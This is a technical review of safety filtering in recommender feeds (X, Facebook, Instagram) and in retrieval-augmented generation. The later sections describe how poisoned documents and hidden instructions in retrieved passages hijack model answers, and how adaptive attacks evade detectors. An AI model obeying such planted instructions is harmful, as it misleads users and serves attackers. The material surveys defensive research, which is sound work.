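Here $r$ is the item's predicted relevance, $\rho$ is its psychological risk, and $\tau$ is its "therapeutic" value, meaning its potential to comfort or calm. The user's vulnerability $v$ runs from 0 for a stable person to 1 for someone in an extreme crisis. When $v$ is 0, the ranking doesn't change. Operators set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, so they can make the penalty stricter without promoting more comforting material.

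The evaluation was a simulation and involved no vulnerable users. The researchers used a public set of film ratings and had a language model assign a risk and a therapeutic value to each film from its title, genres and synopsis. They then raised $v$ step by step. These were the results with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.2:

| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) |
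|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

NDCG measures how well the order matches a user's own ratings, and a perfect order scores 1. The loss of accuracy is about a third at the highest vulnerability, although the paper calls it slight.

The fall to zero partly results from how the simulation works. RankAid lowers films that the language model labels as risky, and the evaluation counts harmful films using labels from the same model. If the model failed to label a dangerous film as harmful, the formula wouldn't lower it and the evaluation wouldn't count it. The sample labels are plausible, with *Toy Story* as therapeutic and the serial-killer thriller *Copycat* as harmful, but the paper describes no check by clinicians.

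RankAid's penalty has the same weakness as the five-item example. When $v$ is 1, the formula changes the score gap between an average harmful film and an average therapeutic one by 0.22, so a harmful film that leads by more than that in predicted relevance stays ahead. An operator can prevent this by raising $\alpha$ or adding a cap.

Estimating $v$ is a harder problem. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues assume that another system does this, for example from what a person writes. If that system missed someone in crisis, that person would get the ordinary ranking. To find the people it misses, a platform would have to infer the mental health of all its users, which many people would consider a harm in itself.

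### Harm that remains after perfect filtering

The methods above try to keep harmful items away from the top of the list. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) find in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* that even a recommender that never shows harmful items can cause harm by changing what people look for elsewhere.

In their model, a user either clicks on a recommended item, with probability $p$, or goes off and finds something independently. An item found that way is harmful with probability $q$. The chance of harm is therefore $(1-p)q$. If the recommender wants clicks but also subtracts a penalty for harm, its objective is

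$$p - \lambda(1-p)q = p(1+\lambda q) - \lambda q.$$

As long as $q$ is fixed, the list with the highest $p$ is the best choice for any $\lambda$. A platform could therefore add a very large harm penalty to its objective and still get exactly the recommendations that maximise clicks.

But in the second part of the model, each item a person watches shifts their preferences slightly towards similar items, so $q$ depends on past recommendations. Suppose violent but permitted thrillers have a click rate of 80% and gentler films 75%, and $q$ starts at 20%. The thrillers look safer at first, with a 4% chance of harm against 5%. If months of thrillers raise $q$ to 40%, their chance of harm rises to 8%, while for someone shown the gentler films instead it stays at 5%.

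Chee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the recommendations would alter the tastes that the user eventually settles into, and use this to improve the recommendations. A natural alternative is to find the best list for the user's current tastes, work out how that list will change those tastes, and repeat. They prove that this can do arbitrarily badly, because each step treats tastes as fixed and the harm penalty again has no effect.

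They tested this method on film ratings, counting a film as harmful if its IMDb parental guide listed it as "severe" for violence, drugs or another category. For science fiction, the chance of harm was 3.7%, compared with 5.4% for a recommender that treated tastes as fixed. For fantasy, it was 3.4% compared with 4.0%, and clicks rose in both genres.

These results come from simulated users whose tastes shift exactly as the model assumes, at rates the researchers chose. It is less clear how strongly recommendations shift real users' tastes. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which the "For You" feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no lasting effect on hostility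 between parties. None of these studies measured whether people went looking for harmful material.

If the effect is real, better filters can't remove it, because every item on the list is already permitted. An operator would have to change how the ranker orders permitted items, for instance by limiting how many violent thrillers one person gets in a row.

### Arguments for and against demotion

Supporters of demotion argue that it reduces harm without removing content. Oak and colleagues prefer it to deletion because it preserves diverse viewpoints and freedom of expression. Chenyan Jia, a researcher on the X experiment, told Northeastern Global News, "We didn't remove anything", and said that removing posts might raise concerns about censorship.

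Demotion also does less damage than removal when the classifier is wrong. Item D in the five-item example had a 30% chance of being harmful. A hard filter with a 25% threshold would remove it, which would be a mistake seven times out of ten, while the penalty only moved it down one place.

Critics object that demotion is hard to notice. In the X experiment, 74.2% of participants said the browser extension hadn't affected their experience, though this figure includes the control groups, whose feeds hadn't changed. Demotion is even harder for authors to notice than for viewers, because authors can't see other people's feeds. On X, a post has a different score for every viewer, so there may be no single answer to whether X has demoted it. As with eligibility labels, authors can't appeal against a demotion they don't know about, even where the law requires platforms to give reasons. Without appeals,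 the operator learns less about its mistakes.

X's August 2026 release came with a tool that shows users whether and how the ranking has affected their posts, according to a report quoted on Slashdot. The tool is on a settings page called "Under the Hood". Such a tool helps authors most if it distinguishes a safety penalty from an ordinary low score.

The other objection to demotion is that users still see some harmful items. Before the X experiment's intervention began, participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile. A 91.2% cut would leave one or two hostile posts a day. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still reach the demoted posts, so the heaviest users probably saw more of them.

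Demotion suits content whose harm is uncertain or builds up over many views. For example, one or two hostile political posts a day may be acceptable, especially since people disagree about which posts count as hostile. Demotion is not enough for self-harm instructions that a teenager might see, because a single view could do serious damage.

### The Facebook ranking fault of 2021–22

Demotion can also stop working without anyone outside the company noticing. *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (Heath, March 2022) describes an internal Facebook report on one such "massive ranking failure". Over about six months, as much as half of all News Feed views had been open to "integrity risks". The fault could have affected those views, but this doesn't mean that half of the posts people saw were harmful.

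Facebook's engineers first noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021. The feed was not suppressing posts that outside fact-checkers had marked as dubious, and views of these posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. According to the AI Incident Database, the surge faded after a few weeks but returned several times until the engineers fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. During that period, the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Gizmodo reports that the fault dated back to 2019 but began causing problems only in late 2021.

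Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed a software bug but disputed its severity. It said it had found inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. A spokesman told reporters that the article had "vastly overstated what this bug was" (The Jakarta Post, 2022). Both accounts could be partly right, because views of some posts could jump by 30% for a few weeks without changing a long-term average much. The more alarming figures all come from one leaked document, and outsiders could not check them.

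A failed demotion is harder to prove than a broken hard filter. A single banned post in someone's feed is enough to show that a filter has failed. But a demoted post can legitimately appear in a feed, so a failed demotion is visible only in averages over many requests, and those averages also change with the news.

Facebook's engineers saw the averages move within the first month but took until March to fix the cause. Such causes are hard to find because ranking systems adjust scores many times. X's code, for example, makes five adjustments after the weighted sum. One of them can raise a post with few views, by an author with few followers, to around 15th place in the feed. A safety penalty applied before that step could keep a post's views low enough to qualify it for the boost, unless X excludes penalised posts. An operator can catch such conflicts by recording each post's score before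 and after every adjustment. It can also regularly rank posts for a sample of requests with and without the penalty, to check that the penalised posts end up lower.

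## Final filters on the selected list

A final filter checks only the posts that the system has already chosen to display. X's For You feed is a well-documented example because X has been publishing its code since January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). However, nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code matches what X runs (Onyx Digital Intelligence, *Excluded to reduce gameability*, 2026).

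### The order of X's filters

In the May 2026 release, X lists ten filters that run before scoring and two that run after the system selects the top posts. The table merges some of them.

| When it runs | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Before scoring | Duplicates and repeated reposts |
| Before scoring | Posts whose basic data failed to load |
| Before scoring | Posts that are too old |
| Before scoring | The viewer's own posts |
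| Before scoring | Paid posts that the viewer can't open |
| Before scoring | Posts the viewer has already seen or received |
| Before scoring | Posts with words the viewer has muted |
| Before scoring | Posts by authors the viewer has blocked or muted |
| After selection | Deleted posts, spam, violence and gore |
| After selection | Extra branches of the same conversation |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* follows a request through the code released in August and finds that the visibility check, which covers deleted posts, spam, violence and gore, still comes after ranking. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release, describes the same order. Antipov gives the age limit as 48 hours, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* the limit varies between candidate sources.

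The visibility check can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, describes two safety levels, with the stricter one for posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow. In the August code, following an author removes 26 checks. One of these checks looks for a spam label from a classifier that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so it also flags many harmless posts. X won't recommend a post with this label to people who don't follow its author, but followers can still see it.

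Keeping posts flagged as spam visible to followers makes sense, because followers have asked to see the author's posts and a false alarm would hide something they want. Antipov also lists malicious links among the posts that may stay visible to followers, which makes less sense because a link that steals passwords is as dangerous to a follower as to a stranger.

### Reasons to check late

The August code gathers a few thousand candidates and selects 50. With 3,000 candidates, checking all of them would take 60 times as many lookups as checking the 50. According to third-party documentation hosted by Mintlify, the visibility filter runs late because it has to call outside services, and doing so for every candidate would use too many resources. The early filters mostly use data that the pipeline already has, such as the time of posting, which is contained in a post's ID.

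But the extra work depends on where X stores the results of its safety checks. X could presumably keep an approval label in its retrieval index, as LinkedIn does, at least for posts by strangers, and then repeat the check on the final 50 posts.

A late check also uses newer information. According to dicemanorama's (2026) guide to the May release, it catches posts that X has flagged since the earlier filters ran. The gap between those filters and the late check is probably about a second within one request, but it is longer when the system reuses earlier work. X stores up to 750 scored posts for each viewer for three minutes. If at least 500 are available when the viewer refreshes the feed, X skips normal retrieval and scoring. If 1,000 people a minute see a harmful post, a three-minute delay in removing it allows 3,000 more views, compared with about 17 for a one-second delay.

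A single filter on the selected list covers every source that feeds the ranker. If each source had its own safety filter, engineers would have to update all of them whenever a rule changed, and they could launch a new source without a filter.

### Empty slots and wasted scoring

X selects 50 posts but shows only 35. The pipeline cuts the list to its final length only after the last filter has run, according to Mintlify's *Candidate Pipeline Framework*. A feed therefore has fewer than 35 posts only if the late filters remove more than 15. If each post independently had a 10% chance of removal, this would almost never happen. At 20% it would happen on about 3% of requests, and at 30% on 43%.

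Real removals are not independent. When X drops a post, the replies that depend on it can disappear too. Viewers who follow few accounts probably also lose more posts than average, because more of their feed comes from strangers, whose posts go through the 26 extra checks.

The ranker also scores posts that the filter then removes. If the visibility service would reject 2% of 3,000 candidates, the ranker scores 60 posts unnecessarily. Avoiding that small amount of extra work by moving the check before ranking would require 2,950 more lookups. But a rule that rejects half of the candidates should run before scoring, as X's filter for posts the viewer has already seen does.

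### When the safety service does not answer

The visibility filter depends on one service, so a single fault there can leave every post in the feed unchecked. When a filter can't check posts, it *fails open* if it lets them through and *fails closed* if it removes them.

X's early 2026 code failed open, according to the documentation on Mintlify. If the visibility service timed out, the request would continue like this:

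1. The step that fetches the safety verdicts fails. The pipeline logs the error and leaves the posts unchanged.
2. The verdict field of each post is therefore empty.
3. The visibility filter removes only posts whose verdict gives a reason to remove them, so it keeps all of these.
4. The pipeline shortens the list and sends it to the viewer.

An error in the filter itself has the same result, because the pipeline then restores the list from before the filter ran. Mintlify calls this "safe" error handling, since a bug in one filter can't empty the feed, but the viewer may see posts that the filter should have removed.

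An empty field apparently can mean either that the service checked a post and found no problem or that it never checked the post, so the filter treats unchecked posts as clean. A separate "unknown" value would let the operator choose a different rule for unchecked posts.

Some of X's other filters do remove posts when information is missing. The age filter drops a post if its age can't be determined, and another filter drops posts whose text or author details failed to load. In the August code, X also drops a reply if the post it answers didn't load. The early 2026 code would remove a post with no author details but keep one with no safety verdict, though X may have changed this since.

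Even when every service is working, posts can lack the labels that the final filter acts on. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that one spam detector in the August code skips replies in threads started by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts that have a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to government bodies.

The damage a failure does depends mainly on how long it lasts. The invented platform from earlier sections handles 10 million requests a day and shows ten posts on each page. If 3% of the posts about to appear are harmful and the final filter catches 90% of those, viewers see about 300,000 harmful posts on a normal day. The table shows how many more they would see under two kinds of failure, assuming that requests arrive evenly through the day.

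| Failure | If the filter fails open | If the filter fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of requests, spread over a day | 2,700 more harmful posts seen, a rise of 0.9% | 10,000 empty pages |
| All requests for one hour | 112,500 more harmful posts seen, ten times the usual number for that hour | About 417,000 empty pages |

Failing open is probably acceptable for scattered timeouts if the harm is mild or uncertain. It is much harder to defend during a long outage, or on a child's account at any time.

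During an outage, an operator has options besides showing an unchecked page or an empty one. The system could use each post's last stored verdict and remove posts only if they have none. X could also show only posts from followed accounts, since these face fewer checks already. That would still let through any deleted or violent posts by those accounts, but it would keep out unchecked posts by strangers.

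Monitoring can shorten a filter outage. X's pipeline logs how many posts each stage keeps and removes. In the invented platform, the check flags 3.67% of the top-ranked posts. If posts were independent, a working filter that examined 50 posts would remove none on about 15% of requests, and ten such requests in a row would happen less than once in 100 million times. A busy platform could therefore detect a complete outage almost at once. A failure that affected only one country or one kind of content would barely change the total, so the operator should also count removals by country and by kind of content.

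### Limits on repeated exposure

One post about losing weight may be harmless, but 30 in a row could hurt a teenager with an eating disorder. A check on single posts can't prevent this because each one is acceptable. X's main ranking model can't prevent it either, because a post's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. This design allows the system to store and reuse scores, but it means any limit on repetition has to come after that model.

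X already limits repeated posts by one author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the formula

$$m_k = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^{\,k-1},$$

where $m_k$ is the multiplier for the author's $k$-th post. A later step also lowers posts that resemble others near the top of the list. Both steps aim at variety, but an operator could apply the same formula to a sensitive subject.

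Suppose every dieting post scores 1.0 for a particular viewer, and the best posts on other subjects score 0.4. After the multipliers are applied, the first three dieting posts score 1.0, 0.625 and 0.44 and stay ahead of the other subjects, while the fourth drops to 0.34 and falls behind. But if the dieting posts start at 2.0, even the lowest multiplier leaves them at 0.5, so they can fill the whole page. A fixed maximum, such as three dieting posts per page, prevents this.

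The system has to apply that maximum to the final list. Five dieting posts among the 50 selected make up 10% of the list. If the visibility filter then removes 15 posts on other subjects, the same five make up 14% of the remaining 35.

A maximum per page, like a cap on expected harm, doesn't limit what someone sees in a day, so the system also has to count across visits. X already records which posts it has sent to a viewer, so a similar platform could also count how many were on each subject. These counts would be sensitive, since they could reveal that someone often sees posts about self-harm.

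TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid showing a series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and sadness. In November 2023, YouTube said that, for teenagers, it would limit repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain body weights or fitness levels. Neither announcement included figures for the effect on viewers.

An Amnesty International test published in November 2023 suggests that a good deal of repetition remained despite TikTok's limits. The test used accounts set up as 13-year-olds interested in mental health. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to these accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful. The test had no comparison group without TikTok's limits, so it can't show whether the limits reduced the number of these videos.

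A platform could measure this with an experiment. It would have to apply the limit on repetition to everything that some viewers see and compare them with other viewers over several weeks. X's code can withhold particular posts from particular viewers, but that suits tests of single posts.

### Routes around the final filter

A final filter checks only the items that pass through it, and X's feed adds some items later. The system places suggested accounts in the sixth position, a survey in the twelfth when there is one, and prompts at the top. It also adds advertisements after ranking.

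X checks whether the posts next to an advertisement are "brand-safe". This protects the advertiser from appearing beside an offensive post, but it doesn't protect the viewer from an offensive advertisement, which needs its own review. The advertising step can also reorder ordinary posts, which could put posts about violence next to each other again after an earlier step has spread them out. The system should therefore check the spacing after placing advertisements.

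Suggested accounts could weaken the filter for longer. Suppose X drops an account's posts from the feeds of people who don't follow it, because of a label that applies only to recommendations. If the system still suggests that account and the viewer follows it, the 26 stricter checks no longer apply to its posts. An operator can prevent this by applying the recommendation rules to suggested accounts as well as to posts.

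X's three-minute cache may also let unwanted posts through, because it holds posts that have already passed the early filters. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* says that a refresh can skip retrieval and the ranking model, but doesn't say which filters run again. If the filter for blocked authors doesn't run again, someone who blocks a harasser could keep seeing the harasser's posts for up to three more minutes.

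Notifications usually come from a separate system, so a filter in the feed doesn't cover them unless engineers add the same check to that system. Notifications also stay on the phone, so if a platform sends one with a violent image and removes the post a minute later, the image may remain on the lock screen. The system should check the post just before sending the notification, and leave out the image if the check fails to return a result.

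### The Instagram Reels fault of February 2025

On February 26, 2025, Instagram users in many countries reported that their Reels feeds had filled with graphic violence. Some had chosen the strictest setting for sensitive content. Meta apologised the next day and said it had fixed an error that caused Instagram to recommend videos it should not have. It also said the error was unrelated to the moderation policy changes it had announced in January. Meta did not publicly say which part of the system had failed or how many people had seen the videos.

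CNBC reporters saw "sensitive content" labels on several of these videos. Instagram had apparently recognised the content of at least those videos, so the fault was probably in a later step that should have used the labels. But Instagram may use one label to show a warning and another to keep a video out of recommendations, and the recommendation label could have been missing.

Several faults would fit what users saw, and each would need a different repair. A filter could have failed open when it couldn't read the labels, which would need a different rule for missing labels. A new source of videos could have bypassed the filter, which would need a check that covers every source. Or someone could have changed a setting by mistake, which would need a test before each change of settings. Users noticed the problem within hours, which suggests that a hard filter failed, rather than a demotion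 like the one that failed at Facebook in 2021–22, but it doesn't identify the filter.

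## Screening documents before a language model reads them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), one bad page can determine the whole answer, even if the user never opens it. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) added one malicious passage to the ten that a model used to answer short factual questions. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 66–97% of the questions when the passage contained instructions to the model, and for 37–80% when it contained only a false claim.

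Researchers call a document "poisoned" if someone has planted or altered it to change what the model writes. A check before the model reads has to deal with poisoned documents and with some that nobody has tampered with:

- **False content**, such as a page that names Mount Fuji as the world's highest mountain. Other documents usually contradict it.
- **Hidden instructions**, meaning text addressed to the model, such as an order to ignore the user's question. Human visitors to the page may not see this text, and it need not contain any false statement.
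- **Accurate but dangerous information**, such as correct directions for making a toxin. Other documents may well agree with it.

Most of the research concerns the first two. Comparing documents can expose a false claim, but it makes correct instructions for making a toxin look more reliable. An operator needs a harm classifier to catch dangerous information, especially since embedding models readily retrieve such passages for malicious requests.

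### Controlling which documents enter the collection

The earliest defence in the pipeline is to control sources. An operator can accept documents only from known suppliers, record where each one came from, and strip invisible text from web pages. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also describes a method that adds a source's authority to the document's retrieval score.

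Few researchers work on this stage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by the point where each attack or defence first acts.

| Point in the pipeline | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Adding documents | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Between retrieval and the answer | 1 | 21 |
| Access to private documents | 16 | 19 |

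Two of the four early defences record where documents came from. The other two trace a bad answer back to the documents responsible, which helps only after someone has noticed the answer. None of the four keeps planted documents out, but a planted document does no harm until a model reads it, and a later check can still remove it before then.

Planted documents are also very rare in the collection. PoisonedRAG, an attack that many later papers use as a test, plants five passages for each question it targets. Xu and colleagues list a 97% success rate for it on Natural Questions, a standard question set. Its collection has about 2.7 million texts, according to *PRA-RAG* (2026). The hypothetical classifier from earlier sections, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would flag an average of 4.5 of the five planted passages, along with about 26,800 harmless ones.

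If the system retrieves ten documents and all five planted ones are among them, the same classifier flags an average of 4.5 planted documents and 0.05 harmless ones. But most questions are not under attack. If one in 1,000 is, only about 4% of the documents it flags at retrieval will be planted. A filter's false-positive rate on ordinary questions therefore matters as much as its success against attacks.

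Source control works best for a company's own files, where the operator knows who wrote what and already has to check document permissions. It is less reliable on the open web, where anyone can publish and an attacker may be able to edit a page on a trusted site.

### Detecting planted documents at retrieval

A filter at retrieval examines each candidate document, or the whole retrieved set, for signs of tampering. The simplest kind measures how predictable the text is to a language model. This can catch the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce, but not fluent malicious text. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that such a filter missed all of the original PoisonedRAG attack passages.

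Other filters appear to do much better, partly because the test passages are easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG's published code adds the same kind of telltale wording to every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym removed this wording and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of the altered passages for the questions they targeted. One published filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%. The test used only 40 questions and Kumar and Sahaym's rebuilt version of the filter.

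According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), any filter that uses only the surface of the text has this weakness because the attacker controls that surface.

TrustRAG looks for groups of unusually similar documents instead, since passages planted for the same question tend to resemble one another. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on sets of ten documents, five of them planted. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the planted documents and 12% of the harmless ones. When they gave it only the five best matches for each question, nearly all of which were planted, it left the model with no documents for 84 of 100 questions. For those questions, the attacker could no longer choose the answer but had still made retrieval useless.

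### Demotion by a reranker that compares documents

A reranker can move suspicious documents far enough down the ranking that the model doesn't read them. Tran and colleagues give only one example, GRADA, which links similar documents in a graph and uses these links to push poisoned ones down. If the system retrieves 20 documents and the model reads the top five, a document with little similarity to the others may fall to sixth place or below.

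Demotion protects a RAG user only if the document falls below the cut-off. Someone scrolling a feed may stop before reaching a demoted post, but the model receives every document above the cut-off. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, found that a poisoned passage had an unusually strong influence on the answer wherever it appeared in the input. Moving it from first place to fifth would probably do little to reduce that influence.

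Several planted documents that agree could also look well supported. This kind of reranker therefore probably works best against a single planted document, while TrustRAG's clustering works best against a group.

### Checking whether the documents agree

A consistency filter compares the claims in the documents. *RADAR* (2026) describes one that works in three steps:

1. A language model writes a short answer from each document.
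2. A second model judges whether each pair of answers agree or contradict each other.
3. The system treats the documents as points in a graph and divides them into a reliable set and an unreliable one. Only the reliable set goes to the model that writes the final answer.

RADAR can also include its previous answer in the graph, so new evidence must outweigh it. This helps with facts that change over time, such as who holds an office.

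*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter before retrieval with a consistency check after it. The filter looks for tight clusters of similar documents. It also has a language model extract each document's main entities, purpose and relations, and compare them with those of ten documents that the researchers had verified by hand. It removes a document only if both tests flag it. Requiring two tests to agree protects more harmless documents than either would alone, but it also lets more harmful ones through.

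The second filter asks a language model whether each retrieved document fits the question, the other documents and the model's own knowledge. This last check could count against a correct document if a fact has changed since the model was trained.

The table gives results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Each cell shows the figure without a defence, then with SeCon-RAG.

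| Model | Attack success, 100% poisoning | Attack success, 20% poisoning | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 98.2% → 3.6% | 58.0% → 4.5% | 75% → 83% |
| Qwen-7B | 98.2% → 2.3% | 65.5% → 21.8% | 67% → 76% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 96.4% → 10.9% | 57.3% → 18.4% | 70% → 84% |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% → 2.4% | 30.5% → 5.5% | 81% → 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.1% → 8.0% | 46.4% → 5.5% | 81% → 86% |

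For most of these models, the lighter attack succeeded more often against SeCon-RAG than the heavier one, probably because a few planted documents don't form a tight cluster and so the first filter keeps them. TrustRAG's results show the same pattern, so an attacker may do better by planting fewer documents.

With no attack, SeCon-RAG raised accuracy by 5 to 22 points across all five models and three sets of questions. Removing poisoned documents can't explain this gain, because there were none to remove. The gain may have come from removing irrelevant documents or from telling the model to use its own knowledge as well. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how many useful documents SeCon-RAG discarded, and Kumar and Sahaym note that its evaluation reports no false-positive rate. They also found that its test code adds PoisonedRAG's telltale wording.

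Removing the second filter weakened the defense more than removing the first. With Mistral-12B on HotpotQA under the heaviest attack, attack success rose from 8% to 25% without the first filter and to 56% without the second. The method was also slower than TrustRAG, taking 1.06 minutes per batch on Natural Questions compared with 0.67.

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence with three layers. It clusters the retrieved documents with a second, independent embedding model, looks for a structure typical of planted passages, and then has a language model check consistency. On three sets of questions, attack success fell from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14%, and from 64% to 4%. Accuracy under attack rose from 13–33% to 58–76%. According to Kumar and Sahaym, this evaluation also lacks a false-positive rate.

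### Measuring each document's influence on the answer

If one passage in ten makes the model contradict the other nine, that passage must have had an unusually strong effect. Choudhary and colleagues estimate this effect from attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly each word it writes draws on each word it has read. They treat the weights as a convenient sign of influence, not as proof of what caused the answer.

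Their Attention-Variance Filter calculates each passage's share of the attention. It removes the passage with the largest share if the variance of the shares exceeds a threshold, which is 26.2 in one version. Suppose one of ten passages gets 28% of the attention and the others get 8% each. The variance is

$$\frac{(28-10)^2 + 9\,(8-10)^2}{10} = 36,$$

so the filter removes the first passage. If that passage had 19% and the others 9% each, the variance would be only 9 and the filter would keep all ten. The filter repeats this step until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the operator allows.

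When one in ten passages was poisoned, attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time without a defence. With the filter, they succeeded 5 to 7% of the time on average on each of three sets of questions. The filter lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on average when there was no attack. DeepSeek-R1 remained more vulnerable than the other models. On one set of questions, hidden instructions still succeeded against it 10 to 26% of the time, depending on the filter's settings, compared with 50% without the filter.

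Operators of closed models can't read the attention weights, but a smaller open model can supply them. For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B.

*RAGuard* (2026) describes a more direct test of influence. The model writes an answer from all the documents, then answers again with each document left out in turn. Ten documents require 11 answers, so this takes far more computation than reading attention weights from an answer the model is writing anyway.

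An honest document can also have an unusually strong influence. If only one of ten passages contains the correct answer, the model's output should depend heavily on that passage, but the filter may remove it as a result. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two honest passages support the right answer. A new safety warning that only one page reports would not meet this condition.

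### Answering from each document separately

With isolation, the model answers from each document separately, and the system combines the answers. A poisoned document can affect only one of the separate answers, so the system doesn't have to identify which document is poisoned.

Suppose a system retrieves ten documents, and the answers from seven support A while the other three support B. If an attacker corrupts one of the seven, the vote becomes six to four and A still wins. Corrupting two makes it five to five, and corrupting three lets B win. In general, if $a$ documents support the winner and $b$ support the runner-up, corrupting $c$ documents can't change the result as long as

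$$a - b > 2c.$$

Xiang and colleagues' system, RobustRAG, uses a vote like this for multiple-choice questions. Their main analysis assumes that the attacker adds documents instead of altering existing ones. Two new documents push out the two lowest-ranked of the original ten. If those two supported A, then A leads five to three among the remaining documents, and the attacker can force a tie. If they supported B, A leads seven to one and still wins. To guarantee the result, the winner's lead among the remaining documents must be larger than the number of documents added.

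Written answers need a different method, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing but would count as separate votes. RobustRAG has two ways to combine them:

- **By keywords.** The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. If all ten documents yield an answer to a short factual question, it keeps only keywords that appear in at least two of them. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords, without seeing the documents again.
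- **During writing.** For each next word, the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when it reads each document separately. No probability can exceed 1, so one document can add at most 1 to any word's total. For longer texts, when the two leading words are close, the system uses the word that the model would have chosen without any documents.

The guarantee for written answers comes from checking the worst case rather than from a simple vote count. For the keyword method, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause the system to keep, run the model on each set, and record the worst result. If that result contains the correct answer, no single added passage can make the system miss it, whatever the passage says and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

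This calculation needs the uncorrupted documents and the correct answer, so it can certify test questions but not a live answer. It also assumes a limit on the number of poisoned documents. With one added passage among ten, the guarantee covered 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions, 31 to 38% of short-answer questions about recent news, and 26 to 36% of those from Natural Questions. When five of the ten passages were corrupt, it covered none of the questions.

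RobustRAG can still answer correctly when the guarantee doesn't apply. In the tests with real attacks, at most 15% of the attacks succeeded. The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

The two research teams disagree about how isolation affects accuracy. On the news questions with Mistral-7B, Xiang and colleagues found that the keyword method raised accuracy from 69% to 71% when there was no attack. Choudhary and colleagues, who were comparing the method with their own filter, measured a fall from 72% to 56%. Choudhary's team counted a correct answer as wrong if it also contained the attacker's chosen answer, which may explain part of the difference.

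Isolating documents works poorly for questions that need several of them. For example, a model may need a document about each of two companies to say which is older. RobustRAG can put passages into small groups, but one poisoned passage then affects its whole group. *PRA-RAG* instead samples overlapping sets of three from eight retrieved texts. If one text is poisoned, 62.5% of the possible sets are clean, but this falls to 36% if two are poisoned.

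### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Xu and colleagues found that few researchers test their defences against attackers who know how the defence works. RobustRAG is an exception, since its guarantee covers such attackers. Choudhary and colleagues also designed attacks to get past their own filter, and these succeeded up to 35% of the time. The attacks needed full access to the model and the other documents, and took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question, so the researchers tried only 20 questions from each set. TRIS was also weaker against an attack that used knowledge of the retriever's internals, reducing its success rate from about 74% to 28%.

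Kumar and Sahaym built a detector and simulated an attacker who could repeatedly check whether a document had passed it. About 98% of the attacker's documents got through. An operator can make this trial and error harder by limiting how many documents one account can submit and how much the system reveals about rejected ones.

A filter can also fail because its threshold no longer suits the documents it receives. In another test, Kumar and Sahaym removed a different surface cue from planted medical documents. Their detector still scored most planted documents higher than harmless ones, but at its existing threshold it missed 99% of the planted documents. A threshold that allowed 5% false positives would have reduced the misses to 32%. An operator who monitored only how well the detector ranked documents would not have noticed the problem. Kumar and Sahaym also examined 21 published evaluations,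 and 12 of them gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

Consistency filters fail when the honest documents are not in the majority. Kumar and Sahaym planted five documents for each question and tested one of these filters on the ten documents retrieved. The filter missed 79 to 100% of the planted documents and removed 19 to 53% of the harmless ones, probably because the planted documents agreed with one another.

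Most defences also assume that the attacker targets a fixed list of questions. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 64 attacks have a broader aim, such as changing the answers to any future question about one company, or extracting as much private text as possible. Only two of the 56 defences address such aims, and both protect private data. None was designed mainly to stop planted documents from slanting answers across a whole subject.

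## Checking the generated answer

A language model can write a harmful answer from harmless documents, even if its developers trained it to refuse dangerous requests. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and to 9.2% with retrieval. Harmful documents explain little of the increase, since 94.7% of the retrieved documents were safe and the rate with safe documents was still 7.9%.

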